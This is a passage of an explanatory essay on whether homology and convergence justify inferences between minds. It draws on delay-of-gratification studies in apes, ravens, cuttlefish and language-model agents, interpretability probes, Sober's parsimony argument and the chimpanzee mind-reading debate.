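# Homology and convergence as evidence about minds, from crows and octopuses to language models

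## What are homology and convergence, and what is being claimed about minds?

Homology and convergence are biologists' two main explanations for similarities between species. A similarity is homologous when both species inherited the trait from a common ancestor. It is convergent when the trait arose separately in each lineage, usually under similar demands. The distinction comes from comparative anatomy, where it applied to bones and organs. People who study animal minds adopted it because they can observe what an animal does but seldom the process behind it, and how a similarity arose affects what they can conclude about that process. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a stranger version of the same problem because they behave like people in many respects but share no ancestor with them.

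### One behaviour in four systems

In psychology, delay of gratification means passing up a small reward now for a better one later. In the best-known test of it, the Stanford marshmallow test of 1972, children could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited.

Chimpanzees can do it. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, offered five chimpanzees two grape halves immediately or six after a delay, and adjusted the delay until each animal was indifferent between the two. The average came to 122.6 seconds. In a second experiment the wait was a fixed two minutes, and chimpanzees in their first session held out for the larger portion in 72% of trials. Human adults, choosing among snacks such as raisins and M&M's, did so in 19%. (The chimpanzee figure is not a constant of nature: *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision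 Outcomes* gives 54.5% for the same delay.)

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, showed each raven a tray holding a piece of food, some useless objects, and either a stone that would open a baited apparatus or a token that a person would later exchange for tastier food. The bird could not use the stone or token for another 15 minutes. Three ravens took the stone instead of the food in 73.8% of trials, and four took the token instead of the food in 73.2%. When the tray held neither a stone nor a token, the ravens took the food every time.

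In the cuttlefish experiment, each of six animals could eat a piece of king prawn immediately or wait for a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. The researchers increased the delay ten seconds at a time. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*, all six waited, the most patient for up to 130 seconds, and some turned away from the prawn while waiting. Hakai Magazine reports that the team also tested the animals with a shrimp they could never get, to check whether they were waiting merely out of habit.

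Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave a version of the marshmallow test to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each of 20 steps, the agent had to output either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earned two. Agents waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, but that figure depended a good deal on the personas the researchers wrote into the prompts. The odds of eating at any given step were 66 times as high for an agent with a child's persona as for one with an adult's. When the prompt left out both age and appetite, nearly every agent waited.

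The four results should not be compared on one scale, because the tasks differed. The chimpanzee chose once, and the experimenter then took away the other portion, so the animal had no temptation left to resist. The cuttlefish had the prawn within reach throughout. The raven had to choose an inedible object over food. The language model's one-minute delay was just a sentence saying that a minute had passed. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) lists finding the best measure of delayed gratification among the open problems even for these animals.

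The results also support different kinds of conclusion. Rosati and colleagues inferred that patience about food evolved before the human line split from the other apes. That would mean chimpanzees and humans inherited their patience from a common ancestor, and may share the mechanisms behind it. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded instead that planning evolved independently in corvids (the crow family). If so, ravens show what a brain with a long separate history can do, but not whether it works by the same means as an ape's. The cuttlefish researchers suggest that self-control in their animals is a by-product of lying camouflaged and motionless for long stretches, which is not how patience evolved in apes.

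A language model may also have learned about all this from its training text. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had switched from a sooner payment to a later one explained the switch by describing how humans tend to value immediate rewards. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran the marshmallow task on eight models and sorted the reasons that agents gave just before eating. Agents with a child's persona cited impulse or craving in 54% of cases, while those with an elderly person's persona weighed costs and benefits in 64%. People portray children and elderly people in much the same way when they write. The researchers treat the stated reasons as text that needs explaining and draw no psychological conclusions from them, which seems right.

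### Why the verdict depends on the level of description

Brigandt's *Homology* gives the modern definition, under which two structures in different species are homologous if both derive from the same structure in the common ancestor, whether or not their functions are similar. The anatomist Richard Owen, who fixed the terminology in 1843, before Darwin had published on evolution, called a homologue the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He called a part that merely does the same job an "analogue", and biologists still call convergent traits analogous. A mammal's windpipe and an insect's air tubes both carry air, but they develop quite differently and are not the same organ.

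Whether a trait is homologous or convergent depends on how the trait is defined. Memorial University's *Evolutionary processes* explains that a bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, since both animals inherited their forelimbs from an early reptile-like ancestor that did not fly. Brigandt adds that homologous structures and homologous genes do not always occur together. A structure that two species inherited may develop through different genes in each, and an inherited gene may help build structures that arose separately (deep homology, discussed in a later section).

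A claim that a behaviour such as patience is "the same" in two species should also specify the level at which it is the same. Humans and cuttlefish both have nerve cells, very probably inherited from a common ancestor, but their large brains evolved separately. Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives, and their general willingness to wait is presumably homologous. Yet the bonobos in the grape experiment reached indifference at 74 seconds, far sooner than the chimpanzees. Rosati and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees became more patient because they live where fruit is scarcer and less predictable. The capacity to wait may therefore be old, even if its present strength is recent.

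Behaviour leaves few fossils, so biologists mostly judge whether a shared trait is homologous or convergent by looking at which species on the family tree have it. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos will wait for food, whereas the marmosets and tamarins tested in a similar way gave up much sooner. A single origin among the apes is a simple explanation for this pattern. Ravens will also wait, but rats, pigeons and chickens, which sit on the branches between ravens and apes, all find it hard. If ravens and apes had inherited their patience from a common ancestor, many lineages in between must have lost it.

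### Distances on the tree, and a system that is not on it

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago by most estimates, though some estimates are earlier. Humans and birds last shared one about 320 million years ago, the figure Kabadayi and Osvath use.

Insects and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are equally distant relatives of ours, because both belong to a branch of animals that split from ours near the beginning of animal history. The date of the split is disputed. Researchers estimate it with molecular clocks, which use dated fossils to convert genetic differences into time, and the result depends on which fossils they choose. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* puts the split between 582 and 569 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence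 estimates for animals* argues for older dates, with the first animal divergences more than 635 million years ago. One reason it gives is that a clock limited to a young maximum age places the ancestor of all animals at about 590 million years ago, some 60 million years after the earliest chemical traces of animals in rock. "At least 570 million years" is a safe estimate on either view, and the difference doesn't affect any conclusion about minds.

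A language model has no place on this tree because it descends from no animal. It is connected to people through the text they wrote. Text can still be a common cause, meaning a single source that makes two systems resemble each other, but it is very different from a shared ancestor.

### How a language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A program first cuts the input text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the network converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, 36 in the small model discussed below. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text into each list, so the list for "it" can include the fact that "it" is a shrimp. A further step then transforms each list separately.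 The layer adds its results to the lists, which go on to the next layer. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Billions of numbers, called weights, govern these steps, and they start out random. Training shows the network enormous amounts of text and penalises bad predictions. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a network that predicts text very well. Nobody puts in a map of the world or a list of aims by hand. If the finished network contains such things, it is because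 they helped to lower the penalty, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

This stage produces a model that can continue any text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, and then on its own answers, which are scored by people, other models or automatic checkers. Training on the scores makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Post-training therefore rewards results as well as resemblance to human writing. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the actions the model writes down and feeds the consequences back to it as more text.

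### World models, planning and goals

Three common claims about language models are that they have world models, that they plan, and that they have goals. Each claim has a weaker and a stronger version, so two people who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about a claim if they have different versions in mind.

| Term | Working definition | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
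| World model | An internal state that tracks the structure of a domain and that the system uses to choose its outputs | The state follows some features of the domain, and outputs depend on it in familiar cases | The state forms a connected whole that also gives right answers about new or imagined situations |
| Planning | Choosing present steps because of a represented later outcome | Some state stands for the later outcome and tips the present choice | The system compares possible courses of action by where they lead, including in situations it has not met |
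| Goal | A represented target that is compared with the present state and steers behaviour across changed circumstances | The system corrects deviations from a target over some range of conditions | The target persists across settings, and the system finds new means when the usual ones fail |

A thermostat has a goal on the weak reading. It compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, whether the cold comes from an open window or a winter night. It does not look for another source of heat when the boiler breaks. The marshmallow agents are harder to classify. Their prompt gave them the points to aim for, and changing the persona changed what most of them did, so the results are little evidence that the model has a lasting target of its own. They are compatible with a target that the prompt sets up for one run.

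Kabadayi and Osvath set a demanding standard for planning. The skills they list include representing an event distant in time, resisting something in view for the sake of something that is not, and understanding which present action leads to the later result. Choosing the stone may not require all of these. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, points out that the birds had learned before the test that the stone and the token brought rewards. A raven might therefore choose the stone because stones of that sort have become attractive. Such an attraction would fall short of even the weak reading, since it reflects past rewards and need not represent anything in the future.

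### Reading a state and changing it

Behaviour alone often leaves that sort of question open. With a language model, researchers can also look inside, because they can read every number in the network. They use two main kinds of tool, which give evidence of different strength.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read specific information out of a network's internal activity. To test whether a model represents a preference for later rewards, for example, researchers could run the model on many prompts, record the list of numbers **h** at some layer each time, and label each case "sooner" or "later". They would then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the formula also works on prompts not used in the fitting, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

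In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer shifts towards that of the run they copied from. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the model's activity as it runs to push the model towards, say, "later", or subtract the list to push it towards "sooner".

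In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used all of these on Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with about four billion weights. Their probe did best at layer 26, where it read the preference with 99.2% accuracy. Steering had only a weak effect at that layer and worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22 it multiplied the odds of a long-term over a short-term answer by about 3.4. A likely explanation is that the choice forms in the earlier layers and layer 26 largely reflects it, so steering there comes too late. Steering hard enough also damages the model, and at a slightly higher strength the quality of its writing declined. The change in behaviour therefore has to be the predicted one to count as evidence.

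A network can also encode information without using it in the choices it should guide. The same researchers found that time horizons, from seconds to centuries, form ordered clusters in Qwen3-4B's internal activity. They then offered the model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. It picked the larger sum, which would arrive too late, about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order in which the options appeared. Leading commercial models chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases, but the smaller Claude models among them used a crude two-way rule that failed at longer horizons.

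## Why does shared ancestry support an inference from one mind to another?

Someone who touches a hot stove, winces and pulls their hand away knows it hurt because they felt it. When another person or a dog does the same, most people conclude that it hurt them too. Philosophers ask what justifies this inference, a question they call the problem of other minds. The usual objection is that each of us has observed only one mind directly, and one case is a poor basis for a claim about all the others.

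In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that whether one thing is evidence about another depends on whether the two are correlated, not on the size of the sample. A thousand coloured balls drawn from one urn give no information about a second urn if the contents of the two are unrelated, but even one ball gives some if they are correlated. Sober's owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that you own one, but his having a belly button is a fairly good reason to think that you have one too, because of background facts about how people come to have each. An inference from one mind to another also needs such a background fact, and common descent can supply it.

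Sober also asks a narrower question than whether the other creature has a mind. He wants to know what our own case adds to an inference from the creature's behaviour. A scientist can ask which mental state would best explain that behaviour without consulting her own case. Sober calls this third-person inference from behaviour to mind, and he sees no reason to think it impossible.

### Counting evolutionary changes

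Suppose two species, Self and Other, both show some behaviour B. Self produces B through a mental state M. Other might also produce B through M, or through some other mechanism A that works equally well. The question is whether the fact that Self uses M gives us any reason to think that Other uses M rather than A.

Sober borrows cladistic parsimony, a method biologists use to reconstruct family trees. Under this method, the best hypothesis is the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes to account for the species we see. For example, sparrows and robins have wings, but crocodiles do not. If their common ancestor was wingless, a tree that groups sparrows with robins requires wings to arise only once. A tree that groups robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes, because wings either arose twice or arose once and then disappeared in crocodiles.

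Counting evolutionary changes also works for mechanisms. Suppose B is homologous in Self and Other, M and A are alternative mechanisms for B, and a still earlier ancestor lacked B and both mechanisms. If both species have M, one change is enough, because M could have evolved once before the lineages split and both could have inherited it. If Self has M and Other has A, both mechanisms must have evolved, which takes two changes. Parsimony therefore favours the same mechanism in both species. The argument that humans and chimpanzees share a mechanism for patience has this form.

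### From counting to probability

It is fair to ask why anyone should expect evolution to have taken the shortest route. Sober does not treat parsimony as its own justification. He thinks that it matters here only so far as it reflects likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Three assumptions connect the two:

- **Heritability.** A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it. (Descendants need not usually resemble their ancestors. The ancestor's state only has to make some difference in the right direction.)
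- **Chance.** Every probability involved lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Screening-off.** Once two lineages have split, they evolve independently. For anyone who already knows the ancestor's state, one descendant's state gives no further information about the other's.

If M and A meet these conditions, it follows that

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A).

An animal is more likely to have a mental trait if its relative has the same trait than if the relative has an alternative, so finding the trait in one is evidence that the other has it too.

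Sober gives no numbers, but a simple model shows how much the evidence can be worth. Let the last common ancestor already show B, using M or A with equal chance, and let each lineage have a probability *e* of ending up with the other mechanism. Suppose Other has M. Then the ancestor had M with probability 1 − *e*, in which case Self has M if its own lineage did not switch, again with probability 1 − *e*. Otherwise the ancestor had A, with probability *e*, and Self has M only if its lineage did switch, also with probability *e*. So

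Pr(Self has M | Other has M) = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If Other has A instead, Self can have M only if exactly one of the two lineages switched, and

Pr(Self has M | Other has A) = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

| Chance of a switch, *e* | Self has M, if Other has M | Self has M, if Other has A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

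At *e* = 0.1 our own case is respectable evidence about a relative. At 0.4 it is nearly worthless, although the inequality still holds.

Close relatives have had less time to diverge, so *e* should be smaller and the evidence stronger, but Sober points out that this follows only if different lineages change at similar rates. If Other's lineage has a 0.1 chance of a switch and Self's has a 0.4 chance, the two probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42. A single fast-changing lineage is enough to make the evidence much weaker, even when the split is recent.

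The argument raises the probability that Other has M, but that probability may have started so low that M is still unlikely. Suppose the ancestor had only a 5% chance of using M, and *e* is 0.1 on both sides. Before we consider Self, the probability that Other has M is 14%. After we learn that Self has M, it is 36%, so Other is still more likely to use A. Sober (2026) uses empathy as an example in *Ockham's Razor*. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. This is some evidence that chimpanzees feel it too, but it falls far short of showing that they very probably do.

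### Where the argument lapses

The inference fails if B evolved twice. When the species on the branches between Self and Other lack B, the simplest history is that B arose separately in each line. Other's mechanism is then a separate evolutionary change whether it is M or A, so parsimony no longer favours either. Sober's example is "slave-making" in social insects, which nobody should explain by the motives of human slave-owners. The patience of ravens probably also evolved separately from that of apes. If so, our kinship with ravens gives no reason to expect the same mechanism behind their patience as behind an ape's.

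It also fails if A is the ancestral mechanism. If the early ancestor already produced B by means of A, one change from A to M before the split would explain M in both species, and one change after the split would explain M in Self alone. Each explanation requires one change, so counting changes favors neither. If researchers could establish that the last common ancestor itself used A, then M would have arisen in Self's line after the split, and by screening-off it would carry no information about Other. In the model above, both probabilities would equal *e*.

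Known differences in the brain can also remove the reason that kinship gives for thinking Other has M. Suppose M in Self rests on one kind of neural state, Other produces B by a different kind, and their ancestor had neither. Evolving the two neural states takes two changes whether Other's state is a second way of having M or a way of having A, so the count gives no reason to favour M. This does not show that Other lacks M, since many philosophers hold that quite different physical states can realise the same mental state.

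### Morgan's canon against de Waal's parsimony

For most of the twentieth century, the default in animal psychology was against inferring humanlike minds in related animals. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. For example, his dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had first done this by accident and gradually learned to repeat it, which would not require understanding the latch. The canon still has wide support. In a survey reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of the researchers agreed that it is important for interpreting experiments, though many of those who commented warned against applying it blindly.

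Morgan did not consider his canon a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better, though people often do. He warned that simplicity is not necessarily a sign of truth, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the canon. He thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us, and he meant the canon as a check on the temptation to assume so.

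The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued for attributing human-like mental states to other animals, at least to our close relatives. If humans and chimpanzees show the same behaviour, he reasons, explaining it by the same mental states requires fewer evolutionary changes than explaining it by different ones. Sober formalised this way of counting changes. De Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in other animals, which he considers as much of a mistake as seeing them everywhere.

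Both sides can appeal to parsimony because they count different things. On the common reading of Morgan's canon, researchers should minimize the number or sophistication of the mental processes they attribute to an animal, whereas de Waal minimizes the number of changes on the family tree. These aims can conflict, because the hypothesis with the fewest changes may be that chimpanzees have human-like causal learning as well as the simpler associative kind.

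The canon is hard to justify as a general rule. It makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more likely to deny it a faculty it has. A rule of generous attribution would reverse the two risks, so avoiding one kind of error is not enough to justify either rule. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, explains why probability theory does not justify the canon either. If every animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one, then an animal is at least as likely to have the lower faculty as the higher one, whatever the evidence. But the canon compares an animal that has only the lower faculty with one that has both, and deciding which is more probable requires evidence as well as the axioms of probability.

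Morgan thought evolutionary theory supported his canon. Sober wrote in 2000 that Morgan's argument did not work, but he has since changed his mind. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) hold that the argument is good given two things Morgan believed. The first is that any organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and the second is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. On those premises, a higher faculty would not have evolved if it never did anything that the lower one could not do. Clatterbuck and Sober do not defend the canon itself. Their caution seems wise, since an animal might also inherit a faculty that was useful only to an ancestor.

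A weaker version of de Waal's argument holds up better. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that human-like hypotheses about chimpanzees are more parsimonious in the cladistic sense, but doubts de Waal's further claim that this alone makes them more probable than their rivals. A trait's presence in humans still raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, though parsimony does not determine by how much.

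### Povinelli's objection

The hardest test of the kinship argument has been whether chimpanzees are mind-readers, meaning that they have beliefs about what others see, want or know. Philosophers call these second-order beliefs, because they are about somebody's mental state, and distinguish them from first-order beliefs. Adult humans have both. A dog that believes there is a bone in the garden has a first-order belief, but if it believes its owner sees it digging, that belief is second-order.

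Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, deny that our close relationship with chimpanzees helps to settle whether chimpanzees think about minds. They accept that chimpanzees think about behaviour in abstract terms. A chimpanzee can group many instances of pursed lips and bristling hair under something like "threat display", and can expect a charge to follow. Humans presumably inherited the same ability. But the human line may then have added a second system for redescribing the same behaviour in terms of what others see and want. Povinelli and Vonk call this the reinterpretation hypothesis. If it is right, humans and chimpanzees would behave very similarly in social life even though only humans thought about minds. Humans would also inevitably see chimpanzees as mind-readers, because they would use their own second system to interpret chimpanzees' behaviour.

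Common descent does not rule out differences between related species. Some bats find their way by echolocation, although their closest relatives do not. Since splitting from the chimpanzee line, the human line has also changed a great deal, evolving upright walking, a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and language.

The hypothesis fits Sober's scheme as a case where A is ancestral. The behaviour is homologous, the common ancestor produced it by reading behaviour, and M evolved later in only one lineage. The list of bodily changes also suggests a high rate of change on the human side, and rapid change in even one lineage weakens the inference a good deal. Still, Povinelli and Vonk show only that the kinship argument could fail here, not that it does, since nobody has observed how the common ancestor thought.

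An earlier version of the objection seems to threaten the premise that Self produces B *by* M. In passages that Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* reproduces, Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone suggest that deception, grudges and reconciliation were in full operation long before anyone could represent the mental states behind them. They add that even in humans, thoughts about mental states may often be useful descriptions of a behaviour rather than what prompts it. Sober's answer, in a footnote, is that M need not cause B for his argument to work. It is enough that the physical state that produces B in Self also gives rise to M.

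In 2000, Sober applied the method to chimpanzee mind-reading and got a tie. He assumed that the common ancestor had neither first-order nor second-order thought, and that second-order thought can evolve only where first-order thought already exists. If chimpanzees have both, each arose once, making two changes. If they have only first-order thought, second-order thought arose later in the human line, which also makes two changes. On parsimony alone, we should therefore be agnostic about whether chimpanzees have second-order thought, whereas following Morgan's canon would mean denying that they do. The tie would break if chimpanzees did something that first-order thought alone would not lead them to do. Sober holds that the best explanation would then be second-order thought like ours, not some third mechanism.

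Hare, Call and Tomasello looked for such behaviour by letting a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. When one piece of food was in the open and another was behind an opaque barrier, visible only to the subordinate, subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. They had no such preference when the barrier was transparent. They were also more likely to approach food if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it, or if the dominant had been replaced by one that was not there at the time.

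Povinelli and Vonk reply that a rule about behaviour explains each of these results. A subordinate could avoid food because a dominant that was facing the food when it was put down will probably go for it. If a chimpanzee could infer "he has seen it" from a cue, it could also act on that cue directly, so further controls of the same kind will not help. They conclude that the data give no reason to add mind-reading to the behaviour-reading that everyone accepts. Sober calls this a "razor of silence", as opposed to the "razor of denial" in Morgan's canon, and thinks it is much easier to defend.

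Tomasello and Call answer that a single hypothesis about seeing covers all the experiments, while behaviour-reading needs a new rule for each. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober shows how one could weigh this with a statistical score, the Akaike Information Criterion:

score = log Pr(data | the model's best-fitting version) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. His mind-reading model has two: the probability that a subordinate takes food when it believes the dominant saw it, and the probability when it believes the dominant did not. His behaviour-reading model has six, a pair each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence when the food was hidden. The behaviour-reading model will fit the data better, but to get the higher score it must beat its rival by more than four on the log scale, which means making the data about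 55 times as probable. Sober offers the two models as illustrations and does not report which would win. The score also estimates how well a model will predict new data, and a false model can do well at that.

Sober later proposed a direct test, which *Snipping or Editing* (Andrews, 2016) describes. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food from a person had preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober would give each chimpanzee both tasks close together. If chimpanzees have a belief about whether the person will notice them, those that pick the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor as well. If they have only learned one rule about sight and another about sound, the two choices should be unrelated when the set-up is held fixed.

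Andrews doubts that the test would separate the hypotheses. A behaviour-reader could also have a unifying concept, such as *detection*, which need not involve minds, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee that had got away with food both by hiding behind a rock and by keeping quiet might group the two as ways of not being detected, and would then show the same correlation as a mind-reader. This seems right, because a correlation would be evidence of a shared internal state behind the two choices but would not show whether that state is about another mind.

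Povinelli and Vonk propose a test designed to rule out learned cues. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets, for the first time, people wearing these buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue one, she cannot have learned to do so by watching how bucket-wearers behave, and Povinelli and Vonk would conclude that she thinks of that person as seeing her. Andrews also objects to a version of this test that uses goggles, because the animal may have learned that one cannot *do* things while wearing the opaque pair, without thinking about sight.

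The disagreement is partly about what counts as mind-reading. Andrews reports that Penn and Povinelli accepted in 2007 that an animal would qualify if it treated outwardly different behaviours as the same kind because the same mental state lay behind them. This requires much less than a human-like concept of seeing. Shared ancestry with humans might support an inference to the weaker ability even if the full concept arose only in the human line.

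### Other common causes, and none

In Sober's argument, shared ancestry supports the inference because it is a common cause. Other causes that act on two people can also make one person's state evidence about the other's. Children tend to speak Korean if their parents do, though no gene for Korean is involved. Students of the same teacher come to resemble each other. If flu is spreading in one town but not in the next, my having it is evidence that my neighbour has it.

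Sober concludes that the argument from kinship could not apply to creatures that evolved on another planet, because they would share no ancestor with us. He speculates that nothing else would justify reasoning from our own case to theirs. He is more tentative about computers. People build them to produce certain behaviours, such as playing competent chess, and he thinks this is arguably no reason to expect their internal mechanisms to resemble ours. He was writing in 2000, long before systems learned from huge amounts of human text, which is a possible common cause of similarities between them and us. Sober does not infer that aliens or computers lack minds. Researchers could still use third-person inference, working out which internal states could produce a behaviour and looking for evidence that favours one over another, without relying on which internal state produces it in humans.

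## What can convergence show when there is no shared ancestry?

When two species evolved a behaviour separately, kinship gives no reason to expect the same mechanism behind it, but both may have faced the same demand. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) both descended from land animals and evolved flippers, which biologists take as good evidence that flippers help an animal swim. It is harder to say how far similar reasoning works for minds, because a demand can determine what an animal has to do without determining how it does it.

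### Projecting a trait from one lineage to another

Adrian Currie calls this kind of reasoning analogous inference in *Convergence as Evidence* (2013). It uses a link between a trait and an environment in one lineage to infer the same link in another. For example, Currie explains in *Comparative Thinking in Biology* that cats kill by clamping their jaws around the prey's throat, and that the gap between their front teeth and their molars makes room for the windpipe. If a distantly related predator had the same gap, that would be some reason to think it killed in the same way. The inference depends on an adaptive model, a claim that the trait solves a problem in that environment and that natural selection therefore tends to produce it there. Unlike an argument from kinship, which follows a single line of descent, an analogous inference treats each lineage as one instance of a general type.

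The dispute over *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, shows how this works. One hypothesis is that it descended from taller, larger-brained early humans that shrank after reaching the island, as elephants did there. The usual model of dwarfing counted against this hypothesis. It assumed that island animals stay small by stopping growth early. Because brains finish growing before bodies do, the model predicted that a dwarf would have a large brain for its size, but the brain of *H. floresiensis* was only half as big as predicted. Weston and Lister tested the model on other island dwarfs, including two lineages of extinct pygmy hippopotamus, and it failed for them too, which made dwarfing a plausible explanation again.

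Currie, in *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading*, uses this case to set out what makes such an inference stronger or weaker. There are three ways to strengthen it:

- **Use closer relatives.** Animals that develop in similar ways are more likely to respond alike to the same pressure. A defender of the old model could say that it was only ever about hominids, though they would then have to explain why hominids should differ from hippos.
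- **Match the traits and environments more closely.** Pygmy marmosets also bear on how brains shrink, but they evolved in the Amazon Basin and not on an island, so they may be small for another reason.
- **Find more independent cases.** The hippos show that the old model has exceptions. To show what usually happens to the brains of island primates would take many more examples, preferably from primates.

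The main objection is that lineages with different histories may adapt to the same demand differently. Currie (2021), in *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, calls this a problem of causal depth: a lineage's past limits how selection can change it, perhaps so much that an adaptive explanation for one lineage cannot be applied to another. For example, marsupial predators evolved a dog-like skull at least four times, but no known marsupial evolved a cat-like one. This may be because marsupial molars emerge one at a time from a single point on each side of the jaw, while placental mammals have several such points. Or it may be because a newborn marsupial needs a strong jaw to get to its mother's pouch, which limits how much the skull can vary later. In either case, a marsupial lineage could have needed a cat-like bite without evolving one.

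An analogous inference can also fail when the trait does appear. *Thylacosmilus atrox*, a jaguar-sized animal with huge blade-like canines, was long a standard example of convergence with sabre-toothed cats such as *Smilodon*. *An eye for a tooth* (2020) argues that the similarity is superficial and that *Thylacosmilus* was not a sabre-tooth predator. According to Vanderbilt University's *International collaboration draws new conclusions about ‘convergent evolution’ of saber-tooth cats* (2020), its anatomy suggests that it was much less vicious than *Smilodon*. This should worry anyone who studies minds, because people had inferred a common function from a striking outward likeness.

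### Same problem, same computation, same mechanism

A claim that two animals have converged on patience or planning could mean at least three things, each requiring more evidence than the last.

| Conclusion | What it asserts | Applied to waiting for better food |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem solved | Both animals meet the same demand | Both pass up worse food and get better food |
| Same computation performed | Both turn information into action by the same steps, whatever parts carry them out | Both compare the value of the later food with that of the food in front of them |
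| Same mechanism used | The same kinds of parts, arranged in the same way, carry out those steps | Both make the comparison with matching cells and connections |

An animal could solve the problem without making any comparison, for instance if it had a fixed tendency to keep still when preferred prey is in view.

The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates solve the same problem with different mechanisms. Both are camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had light-sensitive cells but no complex eye, so the two lineages evolved the camera design separately. In a vertebrate, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot, whereas an octopus has no blind spot because the fibres leave from the back. Light makes the voltage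 across an octopus's receptor cells rise towards zero, while in our rods and cones it makes the voltage more negative. An octopus focuses by moving its lens, and a human by changing the lens's shape.

Whether vertebrate and octopus eyes perform the same computation depends on how finely we describe it. Both sort light by direction, so neighbouring points in a scene land on neighbouring points of the retina. But a vertebrate's retina has further layers of nerve cells that compare neighbouring points before any signal leaves the eye. An octopus's receptors send their signals straight to the brain, which does that early processing instead.

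Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* describes two general difficulties of this sort. First, one can produce convergences at will by describing traits coarsely enough. Carrion beetles and hyenas both eat corpses, but it isn't clear that this makes them alike in any important way. Second, convergent similarities tend to be shallow. Currie quotes the philosopher Paul Griffiths on traits that share only a function: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge." There are exceptions, but it is reasonable to expect this of two brains that evolved separately.

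### How much a behaviour narrows down its cause

Sometimes very few designs can solve a problem. Separate lineages that solve it are then likely to have the same design, even though they didn't inherit it from a common ancestor. This constraint argument is the best reason to think convergence can show more than that the lineages faced the same problem.

Let B be a behaviour, M a particular computation that could produce it, and A the alternatives to M. The weight of B as evidence for M over A is the ratio

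Pr(B | M) / Pr(B | A).

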